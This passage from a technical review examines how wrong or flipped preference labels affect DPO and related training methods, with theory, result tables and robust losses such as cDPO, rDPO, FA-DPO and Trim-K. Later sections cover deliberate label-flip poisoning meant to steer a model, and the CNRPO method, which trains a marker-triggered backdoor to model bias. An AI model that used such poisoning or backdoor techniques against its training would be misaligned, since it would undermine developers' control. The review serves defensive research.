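The paper's abstract gives only the steepest part of this curve, where a ten-point rise in noise causes a 30-point drop in performance. Liang and colleagues repeat that figure as evidence that DPO is very sensitive to wrong labels, without mentioning that it applies only when the labels are already close to random. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that performance fell much more gradually at the error rates most real datasets are likely to have.

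They also tried to limit the damage with stronger regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Raising β, which holds the model closer to the reference, did not help and sometimes made results worse. Raising dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly hurt performance. Both measures probably failed because they restrain learning from correct labels as well as wrong ones.

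Removing pairs that T5-XXL scored as close in quality worked better, but only against some kinds of noise. Against stochastic and Gaussian noise, a filter that removed more than half the data improved the win rate at every noise level, because most errors were in the close pairs. Random flips affect clear and close pairs equally, so the same filter left the error rate unchanged and did not help. Very strict filtering hurt in all cases because too little data remained.

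The design has two limitations. The same reward model defined the true labels and scored the answers, and the trained model was compared only with the starting model. The result at 45% noise therefore shows only that training brought some improvement. Later experiments used larger models and compared them with stronger opponents.

### When should random flips do little harm?

Im and Li offer a theory of why some datasets tolerate wrong labels better than others. It covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, an older method whose loss, max(0, 1 − m), falls to zero once the margin m reaches 1.

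Their setting is much simpler than ordinary preference training. Each response is one of two tokens, and every prompt belongs to one of two groups, each with a different correct token. The model turns each prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a point on a sphere. Each group's points cluster around a central direction. The theory depends on the angle between the two directions (the separation) and on how tightly each group clusters (the concentration, k). Below, d is the number of dimensions in the embedding and N is the number of training pairs.

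Suppose the separation is large enough, N is at least 25, d is at least 64, and training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Im and Li prove that, with high probability, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is then at most

c · exp(−d k² / (5(2 + k))), where c is a constant,

provided that the flip rate stays below one half by a safety distance proportional to ((2 + k) / k) · √(log N / N).

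The flip rate determines whether the bound applies but does not affect its value, and a larger dataset shrinks the safety distance. A model can therefore tolerate many flips with almost no loss of accuracy if the data is well separated and tightly clustered. The guarantee is of little use for loosely clustered data, because with 512 dimensions the exponential rises from about 0.00004 at a concentration of k = 0.5 to 0.47 at k = 0.125.

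When the groups are less distinct, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1 / (k²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithms. The factor 1 − 2ε is the share of correct labels minus the share of flipped ones, which is the signal left after they partly cancel out. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving the signal quadruples the number needed. By this rule, a dataset with 20% of labels flipped needs 2.8 times as many pairs as a clean one. The multiple is about 6 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. This may partly explain why Gao, Alon and Metzler saw performance drop so steeply above 40%.

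Im and Li first tested the theory on simulated 512-dimensional points, averaging 100 runs per setting. As the flip rate rose, accuracy stayed high for longer when the groups were more concentrated or the training set was larger. They then used sets of statements that Anthropic had collected for testing whether models hold particular attitudes. These sets probably contain fewer errors than HH-RLHF, so the researchers could start close to a flip rate of zero. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for two epochs (passes through the data) with DPO, IPO and SLiC, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels.

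Separation here is the distance between the average embeddings of the two groups. It was 18.3 for statements about willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents who cannot communicate) and 5.1 for statements about a desire to remove safety precautions. Under all three losses, accuracy held steady up to higher flip rates on the acausal trade statements than on the safety statements, where it soon began to fall in an almost straight line towards 50%.

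Separation also depends on the model. On the safety statements, it was 3.3 for Llama 3.2 3B, the least robust of the three models, and 7.2 for the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model, the most robust.

Im and Li suggest checking a dataset's separation before training and using a noise-resistant method if the separation is low. That advice is harder to apply to ordinary preference data, where prompts don't fall into two groups and responses are hundreds of tokens long. Their tests also measured only preference accuracy, not the quality of the models' own answers.

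### Do IPO, KTO and SimPO cope better than DPO?

Practical guides often recommend losses other than DPO when labels are unreliable. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), both KTO and IPO are more robust than DPO. It attributes IPO's robustness to the "bounded influence" of a mislabelled pair.

The formulas don't support that reason. IPO's loss for a correct pair is (m − 1)², so the gradient falls to zero when the margin m reaches 1. For a flipped pair, the gradient has size 2(1 + m), which is 4 at m = 1 and keeps rising with m, whereas the corresponding weight in DPO never exceeds 1. IPO does limit how far correct pairs can push the margin, which keeps m small and may prevent some memorising. In the earlier example of many similar pairs, IPO settles at a margin of 1 − 2ε, which also shrinks to zero as the flip rate ε approaches one half.

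Liang and colleagues trained both methods on the same flipped data. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, two chat datasets (UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison) and one summarisation dataset (TL;DR). GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, for the chat datasets, and with the dataset's own chosen summaries for TL;DR.

| Model and dataset | DPO win rate at 0%, 20% and 40% flips | IPO win rate at 0%, 20% and 40% flips |
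|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6, 86.2, 82.7 | 88.5, 87.3, 82.9 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8, 68.3, 65.8 | 68.7, 64.6, 61.7 |
| Mistral 7B, TL;DR | 63.0, 56.8, 49.6 | 62.0, 57.0, 45.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5, 56.2, 54.0 | 59.8, 55.4, 50.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1, 46.1, 44.7 | 51.8, 50.6, 49.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, TL;DR | 56.8, 42.4, 35.2 | 54.2, 50.8, 51.6 |

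As the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%, IPO lost fewer points than DPO in three of the six rows and more in the other three. Its one large advantage was with Llama 2 on TL;DR, where it lost 2.6 points and DPO lost 21.6. With Mistral on the same data, IPO lost slightly more than DPO. These results give no general reason to prefer IPO when labels are unreliable.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests SimPO on randomly flipped labels, using Mistral-7B-Instruct. Sun and colleagues averaged the two AlpacaEval 2 win rates, raw and length-controlled, with the Arena-Hard score. The average was 26.9 with the original labels, 24.9 with 10% flipped and 23.1 with 20% flipped. The model scored 16.8 before preference training, so SimPO added 10.1 points with the original labels, and flipping 20% of them removed 3.8 points, more than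 a third of that gain. Sun and colleagues did not run DPO on the flipped labels, so their experiment doesn't show whether SimPO or DPO is more robust.

The evidence for KTO is weaker. In *SeaPO* (2025), DPO's results wavered slightly on data whose rejected responses had been picked at random, while KTO improved a little. Both responses in such a pair may be correct, which is a different problem from reversed labels. In 2026, Cho and colleagues trained six modified versions of DPO on the same flipped pairs, but their results at each flip rate don't include plain DPO, IPO, KTO or SimPO. Ranking these four standard losses under random flips would require a new experiment that trains all of them on the same data.

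### Why 10% noise looks severe in some papers and mild in others

Papers differ on what counts as a lot of noise. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls a noise level of 0.3 "low" and 0.6 "high", whereas many other experiments stop at 0.3 or 0.4. The differences in measured damage between papers have at least four likely causes.

The measured drop in win rate depends on the opponent. Suppose wrong labels reduce a model's win rate against its clean-label version from 50%, an even match, to 42%. Against a weak model that the clean version beats 90% of the time, the win rate would fall only to about 87%. Against a strong model that the clean version beats 20% of the time, it would fall to about 15%. These figures use the same odds calculation as the earlier comparison of opponents.

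The same calculation can put published results on a common scale. The last column below estimates how often a model trained with 20% of its labels flipped would beat the same model trained on clean labels.

| Experiment | Opponent | Win rate, clean labels | Win rate, 20% flipped | Estimated win rate against the clean-label version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | text-davinci-003 | 90.6% | 86.2% | 39% |
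| DPO, Mistral 7B, Alpaca Comparison | text-davinci-003 | 69.8% | 68.3% | 48% |
| DPO, Mistral 7B, TL;DR | Chosen summaries | 63.0% | 56.8% | 44% |
| DPO, Llama 2 7B, TL;DR | Chosen summaries | 56.8% | 42.4% | 36% |
| SimPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 (raw) | GPT-4 Turbo | 30.8% | 26.1% | 44% |

The first row shows a fall of only 4.4 points, yet it is one of the worst results on the common scale. Part of the gap may come from different training settings, because Liang and colleagues took the clean-label score from the published Zephyr model instead of training their own. Still, most of the estimates are close to a direct measurement in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026). After two epochs, plain DPO's win rate against clean-label DPO fell from 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped to 34.5% with 30% flipped.

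The effect of wrong labels may also depend on the task. In Liang and colleagues' results, DPO fell by 4 to 8 points on the chat datasets and by 13 to 22 points on the summarisation dataset TL;DR when 40% of the labels were flipped. They suggest that summarisation is more sensitive because its quality is more objective. But the opponent also changed between the tasks, and the pattern is less clear on the common scale, the estimated win rate against the clean-label version. With Llama 2, this rate is 29% on TL;DR and about 44% on both chat datasets. With Mistral, it is 37% on TL;DR but 33% on UltraFeedback.

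Longer training gives a model more time to memorise wrong labels. With 20% of the TL;DR labels flipped, Mistral's DPO win rate fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three, and Llama 2's fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. With the original labels, Llama 2's win rate rose from 49.0% after one epoch to 53.6% after two. The 20% figures for DPO on TL;DR in both tables above match the one-epoch scores, so training every model for three epochs would have shown a larger drop from the same errors.

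Finally, the original labels already contain mistakes. In Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiment, 10% noise meant exactly 10% wrong labels, because T5-XXL's preferences counted as correct. In most other experiments, the flips are added to an unknown number of existing errors. If 20% of the original labels are wrong and a researcher flips another 20% at random, the total error rate is 32%, because some flips correct existing mistakes. The signal 1 − 2ε falls from 0.6 to 0.36, whereas on perfect data the same flips would reduce it from 1 to 0.6. The "clean" model was also trained on wrong labels, so its lead over the model trained on the flipped labels understates the harm that errors do.

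## Does it matter which labels are wrong?

Gao, Alon and Metzler simulated three kinds of label noise and concluded that the damage depends on the share of wrong labels, whatever their type. But in all three simulations, the errors were random and independent of each other. Real labellers can repeat the same mistake across thousands of pairs, and someone with access to a dataset can reverse labels on purpose.

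### Five kinds of unreliable label

| Kind | Example | Effect as the dataset grows |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | A tired labeller clicks the wrong button | The model still ranks responses correctly if fewer than half the labels are wrong |
| Error on a close call | A labeller picks the slightly worse of two good summaries | The ranking stays correct, but the differences look smaller |
| Forced choice between equals | Both answers to a sum are correct, and the form has no "tie" option | Labels split evenly, and the average margin settles near zero |
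| Error tied to a feature | A labeller skims both answers and picks the longer one | The model becomes more certain of a false preference |
| Deliberate flip | Someone reverses labels to steer the model | The push continues as long as the same share of labels is flipped |

Labelling errors made when two responses are similar in quality do little lasting harm because they fit the Bradley-Terry model. Gao, Alon and Metzler simulated this kind of error as stochastic noise. With enough data, DPO learns each reward difference divided by the noise temperature, so a temperature of 2 halves the differences but doesn't change the order of the responses.

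The label on a pair of equally good answers cannot be wrong, but training on it still pushes the margin away from zero. These pushes cancel over many similar pairs if labellers break ties at random. If labellers usually break ties in favour of the longer answer, the model learns to write long answers. B-Pref, a 2021 robotics benchmark, avoids this problem by recording ties. Gao, Alon and Metzler left ties out of their simulations because people who compare texts usually have to pick one.

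Their Gaussian noise also averages out because the error in each score is independent. But a real reward model is likely to repeat its errors on similar responses. If it overrates confident answers, for example, it will do so throughout the dataset, so its labels belong in the fourth row of the table.

People can also disagree without either label being wrong. Suppose 60% of readers want short answers and 40% want detailed ones, and all of them label honestly. DPO trained on the pooled labels settles at a margin of 0.41 in favour of short answers. With more data, that figure becomes more precise, but the model still doesn't learn which readers want which style. Asking the same labeller twice would help separate taste from error, because people are more likely to repeat a preference than a mistake. A dataset with one judgement per pair does not allow this check.

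### Subtracting a known bias

Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, treat the recorded labels as a mixture. Some labels follow the preference that the developer wants to teach, and others follow one or more biases. With a single bias that governs a share b of the labels, the probability that a label favours a given response is

P(recorded) = (1 − b) · P(target) + b · P(bias).

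An invented example shows how this differs from random error. Suppose labellers simply choose the longer response half the time, and otherwise pick the better response 90% of the time. When the longer response is better, it gets 95% of the labels. When the shorter one is better, it gets only 45%, so a model that learns these probabilities ranks such pairs the wrong way round. If each case makes up half the dataset, 30% of all labels are wrong. Random errors at the same overall rate would leave the better response with 70% of the labels in both cases, and the model would rank every pair correctly.

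Afzali and colleagues propose CNRPO (content-aware noise-resilient preference optimisation), which doesn't need the value of b. For each bias, it does need a small extra dataset in which that bias is common. Training has two stages.

The first stage runs DPO on the extra datasets, with a short marker added to each prompt. The model learns to show the bias when the marker is present, for example by writing longer answers. Security researchers call this a backdoor and usually treat it as a threat. Here it lets one model produce both normal and biased behaviour for comparison.

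The second stage trains on the main dataset with the loss

−log σ(γ · h(x) − β · h_ref(x) + α · h(x with marker)).

Here h is the log of the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's under the trained model, and h_ref is the same quantity under the reference model. The settings γ, β and α control the strength of each term, and training treats the last term as a constant. With α = 0 and γ = β, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

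The last term reduces the influence of labels that the bias can explain. In the length experiments, α was 0.45. If the biased version gives the chosen response a log-probability 4 higher than the rejected one, the term adds 1.8, and a pair that would otherwise have a weight of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.14. If the log-probability is 4 lower instead, the weight rises to 0.86, so in this example a label that goes against the bias counts about six times as much as one that agrees with it.

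Afzali and colleagues tested the method on length bias by taking UltraFeedback pairs with large differences in length and marking the longer response as chosen. They trained Llama 2 7B and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model on 150 prompts. The table includes cDPO and rDPO, two variants of DPO that adjust the loss for an assumed flip rate.

| Method | Win rate with 30% and 50% biased pairs | Average answer length in tokens |
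|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2%, 35.5% | 407, 418 |
| IPO | 45.2%, 43.3% | 372, 426 |
| cDPO | 33.5%, 29.4% | 366, 361 |
| rDPO | 57.0%, 58.3% | 450, 472 |
| CNRPO | 48.9%, 46.2% | 363, 352 |

CNRPO produced the shortest answers, so it reduced the length bias. But it did not beat the starting model, and rDPO had the highest win rates. With 150 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about four points, so rDPO's lead is clearer at 50% bias than at 30%. Part of that lead may come from the judge favouring long answers, since rDPO's were the longest. The longer response in a pair is sometimes the better one, so the share of biased labels overstates the share of wrong ones.

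The results on harmful answers were stronger. Afzali and colleagues flipped labels in Anthropic's harmlessness data and scored the trained models' answers with a reward model, where a higher score means more harm. When flipped pairs made up 15% of the data, CNRPO scored 2.94, DPO 3.67 and the best alternative 3.28. With length and harmfulness biases combined, CNRPO scored 2.21 and the other methods between 2.49 and 2.62. These tests did not measure whether the answers remained helpful. A reward model also selected the most extreme biased pairs, so the same errors may affect both the selection and the scores.

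CNRPO had an advantage over the other methods because its extra datasets contained examples of each bias. Developers can get this advantage only if they can name a bias and collect examples of it. Afzali and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that deciding which preferences count as biases is partly subjective. A preference for detailed answers could be a labeller's shortcut or what many users want.

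### Estimating each pair's chance of a flip

Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), introduced in *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), does not require the developer to name the bias. It assumes that labelling happens in two steps. A labeller first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, and then an outside factor, such as distraction or tampering, may reverse the label. The probability of a reversal, ε(x), differs from pair to pair.

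FA-DPO estimates ε(x) with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The features are based on each response's length, the probability the language model gives it, and its implicit reward. For each of these, the regression uses the average of the two responses' values and the size of the difference between them. Xu and colleagues expect more labelling mistakes on long or improbable text because it is harder to judge.

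The loss for a pair then becomes

−log [(1 − ε(x)) · σ(m) + ε(x) · (1 − σ(m))].

The expression in square brackets is the probability of the recorded label, allowing for a flip. With p = σ(m), the pair's weight changes from DPO's 1 − p to

(1 − p) · (1 − 2ε(x)) p / [(1 − 2ε(x)) p + ε(x)].

If ε(x) is zero, this is ordinary DPO. At 0.5 the weight is zero, so the pair has no effect on training, and above 0.5 the update reverses and favours the rejected response. In the earlier example with a margin of 2, setting ε(x) to 0.2 cuts the flipped label's weight from about seven times the correct label's to 2.7 times.

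Xu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and correct values of ε(x), this loss leads to the same best model as DPO on clean labels. They also prove that the regression converges quickly to the right values if the language model already predicts the true preferences. Each proof assumes the other's result. In practice, FA-DPO begins with a warm-up that fits the regression to the early language model, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, preference accuracy was 97–99% with the warm-up and 77–85% without it.

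The main experiments measured preference accuracy on unflipped test labels, and win rate against the fine-tuned starting model on 1,000 prompts. HH_Golden is a version of HH-RLHF in which the two responses differ much more in quality.

| Model and dataset | Flip rate | Preference accuracy, DPO and FA-DPO | Win rate, DPO and FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2%, 73.1% | 67.0%, 66.9% |
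| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6%, 69.8% | 56.4%, 66.9% |
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9%, 70.8% | 64.4%, 69.8% |
| Pythia 1B, HH_Golden | 0% | 98.9%, 99.6% | 87.0%, 88.7% |
| Pythia 1B, HH_Golden | 10% | 93.5%, 99.2% | 34.1%, 88.9% |
| Pythia 1B, HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6%, 98.8% | 26.9%, 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 73.9%, 78.8% | 62.9%, 65.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 65.0%, 78.9% | 56.1%, 68.5% |
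| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 71.4%, 78.1% | 45.8%, 61.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 62.1%, 78.5% | 35.4%, 59.0% |

FA-DPO's accuracy barely fell as the flip rate rose. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels made DPO worse than its starting model, although it still ranked 93.5% of test pairs correctly. rDPO, a simpler correction, also prevented most of that collapse, keeping a win rate of 82.8% on the same data. On UltraFeedback, the DPO win rate for Pythia rose as the flip rate went from 20% to 40%, while its accuracy fell towards 50%, which suggests that this small model's win rates are erratic.

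The way Xu and colleagues created the errors favoured their method. They used a logistic model with the same kinds of features as FA-DPO to compute each pair's flip probability, then flipped every pair above 0.8. During training, they gave FA-DPO only the length features, to imitate an imperfect match. But in the example they plot, the flip probabilities followed average length almost exactly (a correlation of 0.95), so length alone was enough to find most of the flips. The 0% rows are the only test on naturally occurring errors. In those rows, FA-DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback was about five points higher than DPO's, and its win rate was the same.

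FA-DPO also cannot represent the most common example of a biased labeller, one who favours longer answers, because its features record how much the two responses differ in length but not which is longer. It can still learn that people make more mistakes on long pairs. Because it assumes a single true preference behind all the labels, it may treat a minority's honest choices as flipped labels. The longer 2025 version of *When Human Preferences Flip* mentions separate methods that try to serve groups of annotators with different opinions.

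### A defence against deliberate flips

Flipping deliberately selected labels does more damage than flipping the same number at random, because the effects of selected flips can reinforce one another, while those of random flips partly cancel. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose a defence that limits the influence of the pairs whose flips could do the most harm, without trying to identify which labels were flipped.

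The theory covers log-linear models, which are much simpler than full language models. A fixed network turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, ψ(x, y), and training adjusts only the weights θ applied to those numbers. The probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)).

For a given pair, let v be ψ for the chosen response minus ψ for the rejected one. The gradient of the DPO loss is −β σ(−m) v with the correct label and β σ(m) v with the flipped one. Since σ(m) and σ(−m) sum to 1, flipping the label changes the gradient by exactly βv. This change does not depend on θ, so it stays the same throughout training. Its size, s = β‖v‖, is the same whichever response is labelled "chosen". A developer can therefore compute each pair's largest possible effect before training, even if someone has tampered with the dataset.

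Trim-K needs K, an upper limit on the number of flipped labels. It ranks the pairs by s, removes the K highest and runs DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but multiplies the loss of the pair at rank r by exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ) if r is K or less. In the main experiment, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000, so the top-ranked pair had a weight of 0.09, the pair at rank 24,000 had 0.30, and pairs at or below the cut-off had about 1. A very small τ gives Trim-K, and a very large one gives ordinary DPO.

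Yang and colleagues compare the gradient under Trim-K with the gradient of DPO on the full, clean dataset. For any set of up to K flips among N pairs, the difference is at most

trimming bias + K · s(K+1) / (N − K),

where s(K+1) is the largest score left after trimming. The trimming bias is the price of removing good pairs, and it would exist even if nobody had flipped a label. It is never more than K · s(K+1) plus the sum of the K largest scores, all divided by N. The other term covers flips that escaped removal, none of which can shift the total gradient by more than s(K+1).

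Suppose N is 1,000, K is 100, the 100 largest scores average 1.5 and the next is 1.0. The surviving flips shift the gradient by at most 0.11 and the trimming bias adds at most 0.25, for a total of 0.36. Without trimming, 100 flips could shift the DPO gradient by at most 0.15, so the general formula doesn't prove that trimming helps. In this example, the guarantee improves only if the actual trimming bias is below about 0.04, which requires the removed pairs to have an average gradient similar to that of the remaining pairs.

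Yang and colleagues divide the limit on the gradient by the curvature of the loss, a measure of how strongly the data constrain θ, to get a limit for the trained model. This step assumes that training stays within a fixed distance of the reference model. The curvature can be small, which makes the guarantee loose. Adding a penalty for moving θ away from the reference increases the curvature but introduces its own bias.

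### How well trimming worked

The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs with the highest scores, and in a pattern chosen to steer the model towards a particular target. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the DPO model trained on clean labels and each trained model over sets of 100 candidate responses. This divergence doesn't measure the quality of a model's answers, only how far the model has moved.

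| Method | No flips | Random flips | High-score flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

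Trim-K was most useful when the flips fell on the high-scoring pairs, because it then removed all the flipped pairs. The remaining 0.018 is due to the lost data. When Yang and colleagues ran the methods on clean data with K wrongly set to 48,000, the figure was also 0.018 for Trim-K, and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. The zeros in the "No flips" column are for a developer who knows the data are clean and sets K to zero.

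Against targeted flips, Trim-K alone made matters worse, removing only 42% of the flipped pairs along with many good ones. Most of the improvement in the targeted-flip column came from the penalty, and adding Trim-K to the penalty reduced the divergence by a further 9%. WDPO, which was designed for changes in the kind of data rather than for flips, reached a lower divergence, 0.103, but it also moved the model by 0.096 when there were no flips.

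Whether the defence helped depended on the size of the attack. In a test on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the versions with a penalty were closer to the clean model than DPO when 20% or 30% of labels were flipped. With 5% flipped, they were further from it than DPO on all three datasets, so the defence did more harm than the attack alone. Trim-K without the penalty did not clearly beat DPO at any of these rates.

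Choosing K is also difficult. Yang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels and picked K by comparing each result with a clean model, which a real developer would not have. The guarantee requires K to be large enough to cover the actual flips, but the chosen K met this requirement in only 15 of 36 cases. The versions with a penalty still beat DPO at every value of K, but at K = 0 the improvement comes entirely from the penalty.

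In a neural network, a flip's effect on the gradient changes during training, so the theory no longer applies directly. Yang and colleagues tried a network with eight hidden units and 30% targeted flips. DPO's divergence was 0.213. The penalty alone reduced it to 0.141, and Trim-K with the penalty reduced it to 0.115. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps reduced it further, to 0.106. They did not test the defence on a full language model.

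### Does the rate matter more than the type?

The 2024 claim does not hold for all kinds of error. With the same data, training method and 30% flip rate, DPO moved nearly four times as far from the clean model when the flips fell on high-scoring pairs as when they were random, and seven times as far when they were targeted. Gao, Alon and Metzler found no such difference because none of their errors favoured a feature or served a purpose. Their result is still good evidence on random slips, errors on close calls and independent scoring errors, and they tested it on a language model, unlike Yang and colleagues.

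The evidence on feature-tied errors is less direct. DPO collapsed on HH_Golden with 10% of labels flipped, a far worse result than any Gao, Alon and Metzler saw at that rate, but the model, dataset and judge were all different. Xu and colleagues did not run random flips for comparison. A fair test would train the same language model once on random flips and once on length-tied flips, at the same rate, and compare the win rates after correcting for answer length.

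The type of error also determines which remedy works. rDPO assumes random flips, and it came closest to the clean model when the flips were random. Against targeted flips, it moved almost four times as far from the clean model as DPO with no defence. A developer who knows only that about 20% of the labels are wrong cannot tell which outcome to expect. An inexpensive way to check is to have a second judge re-label a sample and see whether the labels it disputes favour longer responses more often than the labels it accepts.

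## Can the loss be changed so that wrong labels do less harm?

A developer can change the DPO loss so that flipped labels have less influence, without trying to find out which labels they are. Most of these changes are easy to compare in one notation. Write ℓ(m) for the DPO loss on a pair, −log σ(m). If the label were the other way round, the loss would be ℓ(−m), and

ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m.

Reversing a label therefore adds exactly the margin to the loss. In the earlier example with a margin of 0.9, the loss rose from 0.34 to 1.24.

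### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. The developer supplies an assumed flip rate ε, and the loss mixes the two possible labels in that proportion:

(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m).

By the identity above, this equals ℓ(m) + εm, which is the DPO loss plus a penalty on large margins. Its slope is ε − σ(−m), so the loss is lowest where σ(−m) = ε, at a margin of

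m = log [(1 − ε) / ε].

This target is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 1.4 for ε = 0.2. If the margin exceeds the target, training lowers it, whereas DPO would keep raising it. The technique is a form of label smoothing, which treats a label as probably right instead of certainly right.

The target limits how firmly a model can memorise a wrong label, but it doesn't correct for the flips. In the earlier example of many similar pairs with 20% of the labels flipped, DPO settles at a margin of 1.4. With ε = 0.2, cDPO settles at 0.75, which is where DPO would settle if 32% of the labels were flipped, because smoothing acts like a second round of random flips.

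cDPO also makes flipped labels more influential relative to correct ones. In the earlier example with a margin of 2, DPO gave the correct label a weight of 0.12 and the flipped one 0.88. With ε = 0.1, cDPO subtracts 0.1 from both, which removes most of the correct label's weight but little of the flipped label's. The ratio of the flipped label's weight to the correct label's therefore rises from about 7 to about 41.

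### Robust DPO

Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced, subtracts the term that cDPO adds and then rescales:

[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

If ε is the true flip rate, this equals the clean-label loss on average. To see why, let m be the margin in the direction of the true label. With probability 1 − ε, the recorded label is correct and the formula applies as written. With probability ε, the label is flipped, and m and −m change places. In the average, the coefficient of ℓ(−m) is

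[−(1 − ε)ε + ε(1 − ε)] / (1 − 2ε) = 0,

and the coefficient of ℓ(m) is

[(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε) = 1.

Only ℓ(m) remains.

At ε = 0.2, rDPO's loss is 1.33 ℓ(m) − 0.33 ℓ(−m), which equals ℓ(m) − m/3. As m grows, ℓ(m) approaches zero while −m/3 keeps falling, so the loss has no lower bound. A pair's weight is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which is DPO's weight plus a constant of 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4. Because of this constant, rDPO's updates don't fade as DPO's do once the model has learned a pair, even if the pair's label is flipped.

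The proof assumes that the model's margins don't depend on which labels were flipped. A large model that memorises its training labels violates this assumption, because it can lower the loss indefinitely by raising every margin in the recorded direction. The correction is also noisy. For a single pair, the standard deviation of the loss is √(ε(1 − ε)) · |m| / (1 − 2ε), or about 0.67 times the margin when 20% of labels are flipped and 2.4 times when 40% are.

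The benefit is that correct and flipped labels get more even weights. In the example with a margin of 2, rDPO with ε = 0.2 gives the correct label a weight of 0.45 and the flipped label a weight of 1.21, a ratio of 2.7. FA-DPO, which estimates a flip probability for each pair, gives the same ratio at the same ε, but it shrinks both weights while rDPO enlarges them.

### The error bound

For log-linear models, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the weights rDPO learns differ from the ideal ones by at most about

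C / (g β (1 − 2ε)) · √(d / n)

with high probability. Here d is the number of adjustable weights, n is the number of pairs, C is a constant, and g is the smallest slope of σ over the possible range of margins. If the training responses cover the relevant features well, the shortfall in average reward has the same form, multiplied by a factor for the quality of that coverage.

Setting ε = 0 gives a bound for DPO on clean labels. Flipped labels multiply that bound by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is about 1.7 at a flip rate of 20% and 5 at 40%. The number of pairs needed for the same bound grows with the square of that factor.

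The bound assumes that the developer knows ε and that the model's weights stay within a fixed limit. That limit rules out the runaway margins described above. For neural networks, the bound has an extra term that doesn't shrink with more data. The bound shows how the difficulty grows with ε but gives no usable guarantee for a language model.

### What if the assumed flip rate is wrong?

Take the earlier case in which flipping 20% of labels turns a 90% preference into 74%. With unlimited data, the two losses would learn these preferences:

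| Assumed ε | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 74% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 80% |
| 0.2 (correct) | 64% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 60% | No finite answer |

When ε is uncertain, a low estimate is safer than a high one. An underestimate still leaves rDPO closer to the truth than DPO. If ε is set above 0.26, the formula gives a target preference of more than 100%, so the margin grows for as long as training continues. The same thing happens on clean data if labellers agree 90% of the time, because even ε = 0.1 then drives the learned preference to 100%.

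In practice, developers pick ε, the assumed share of wrong labels, by trying several values. Chowdhury and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on HH-RLHF, and 0.1 gave the best preference accuracy. That is far below the 25–30% of wrong labels that other researchers have estimated for the dataset. Either many of the disputed labels are not errors, or the errors are not random flips.

### How the two corrections perform

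Chowdhury and colleagues first tested both losses on film reviews. GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, wrote four continuations for the opening of each review, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences. The researchers dropped pairs with nearly equal scores, kept 10,000 for training and flipped 40% of the labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained models' reviews then received these average sentiment scores:

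- clean-label DPO: 0.99
- rDPO: 0.99
- same-data DPO: 0.88
- cDPO: 0.83
- IPO: 0.82

The test suited rDPO because labels were flipped at random and the true preferences were almost always clear. Under those conditions, pushing margins very high does little harm.

On HH-RLHF with its original labels, the gains were smaller. In tests on Llama 2 7B with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO improved the starting model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 45.8%, rDPO by 51.2% and cDPO by 39.2%. cDPO did worse than ordinary DPO in both experiments, as the calculations above would suggest. In a 2026 benchmark, rDPO recovered part of the performance lost to flipped labels, while cDPO recovered none.

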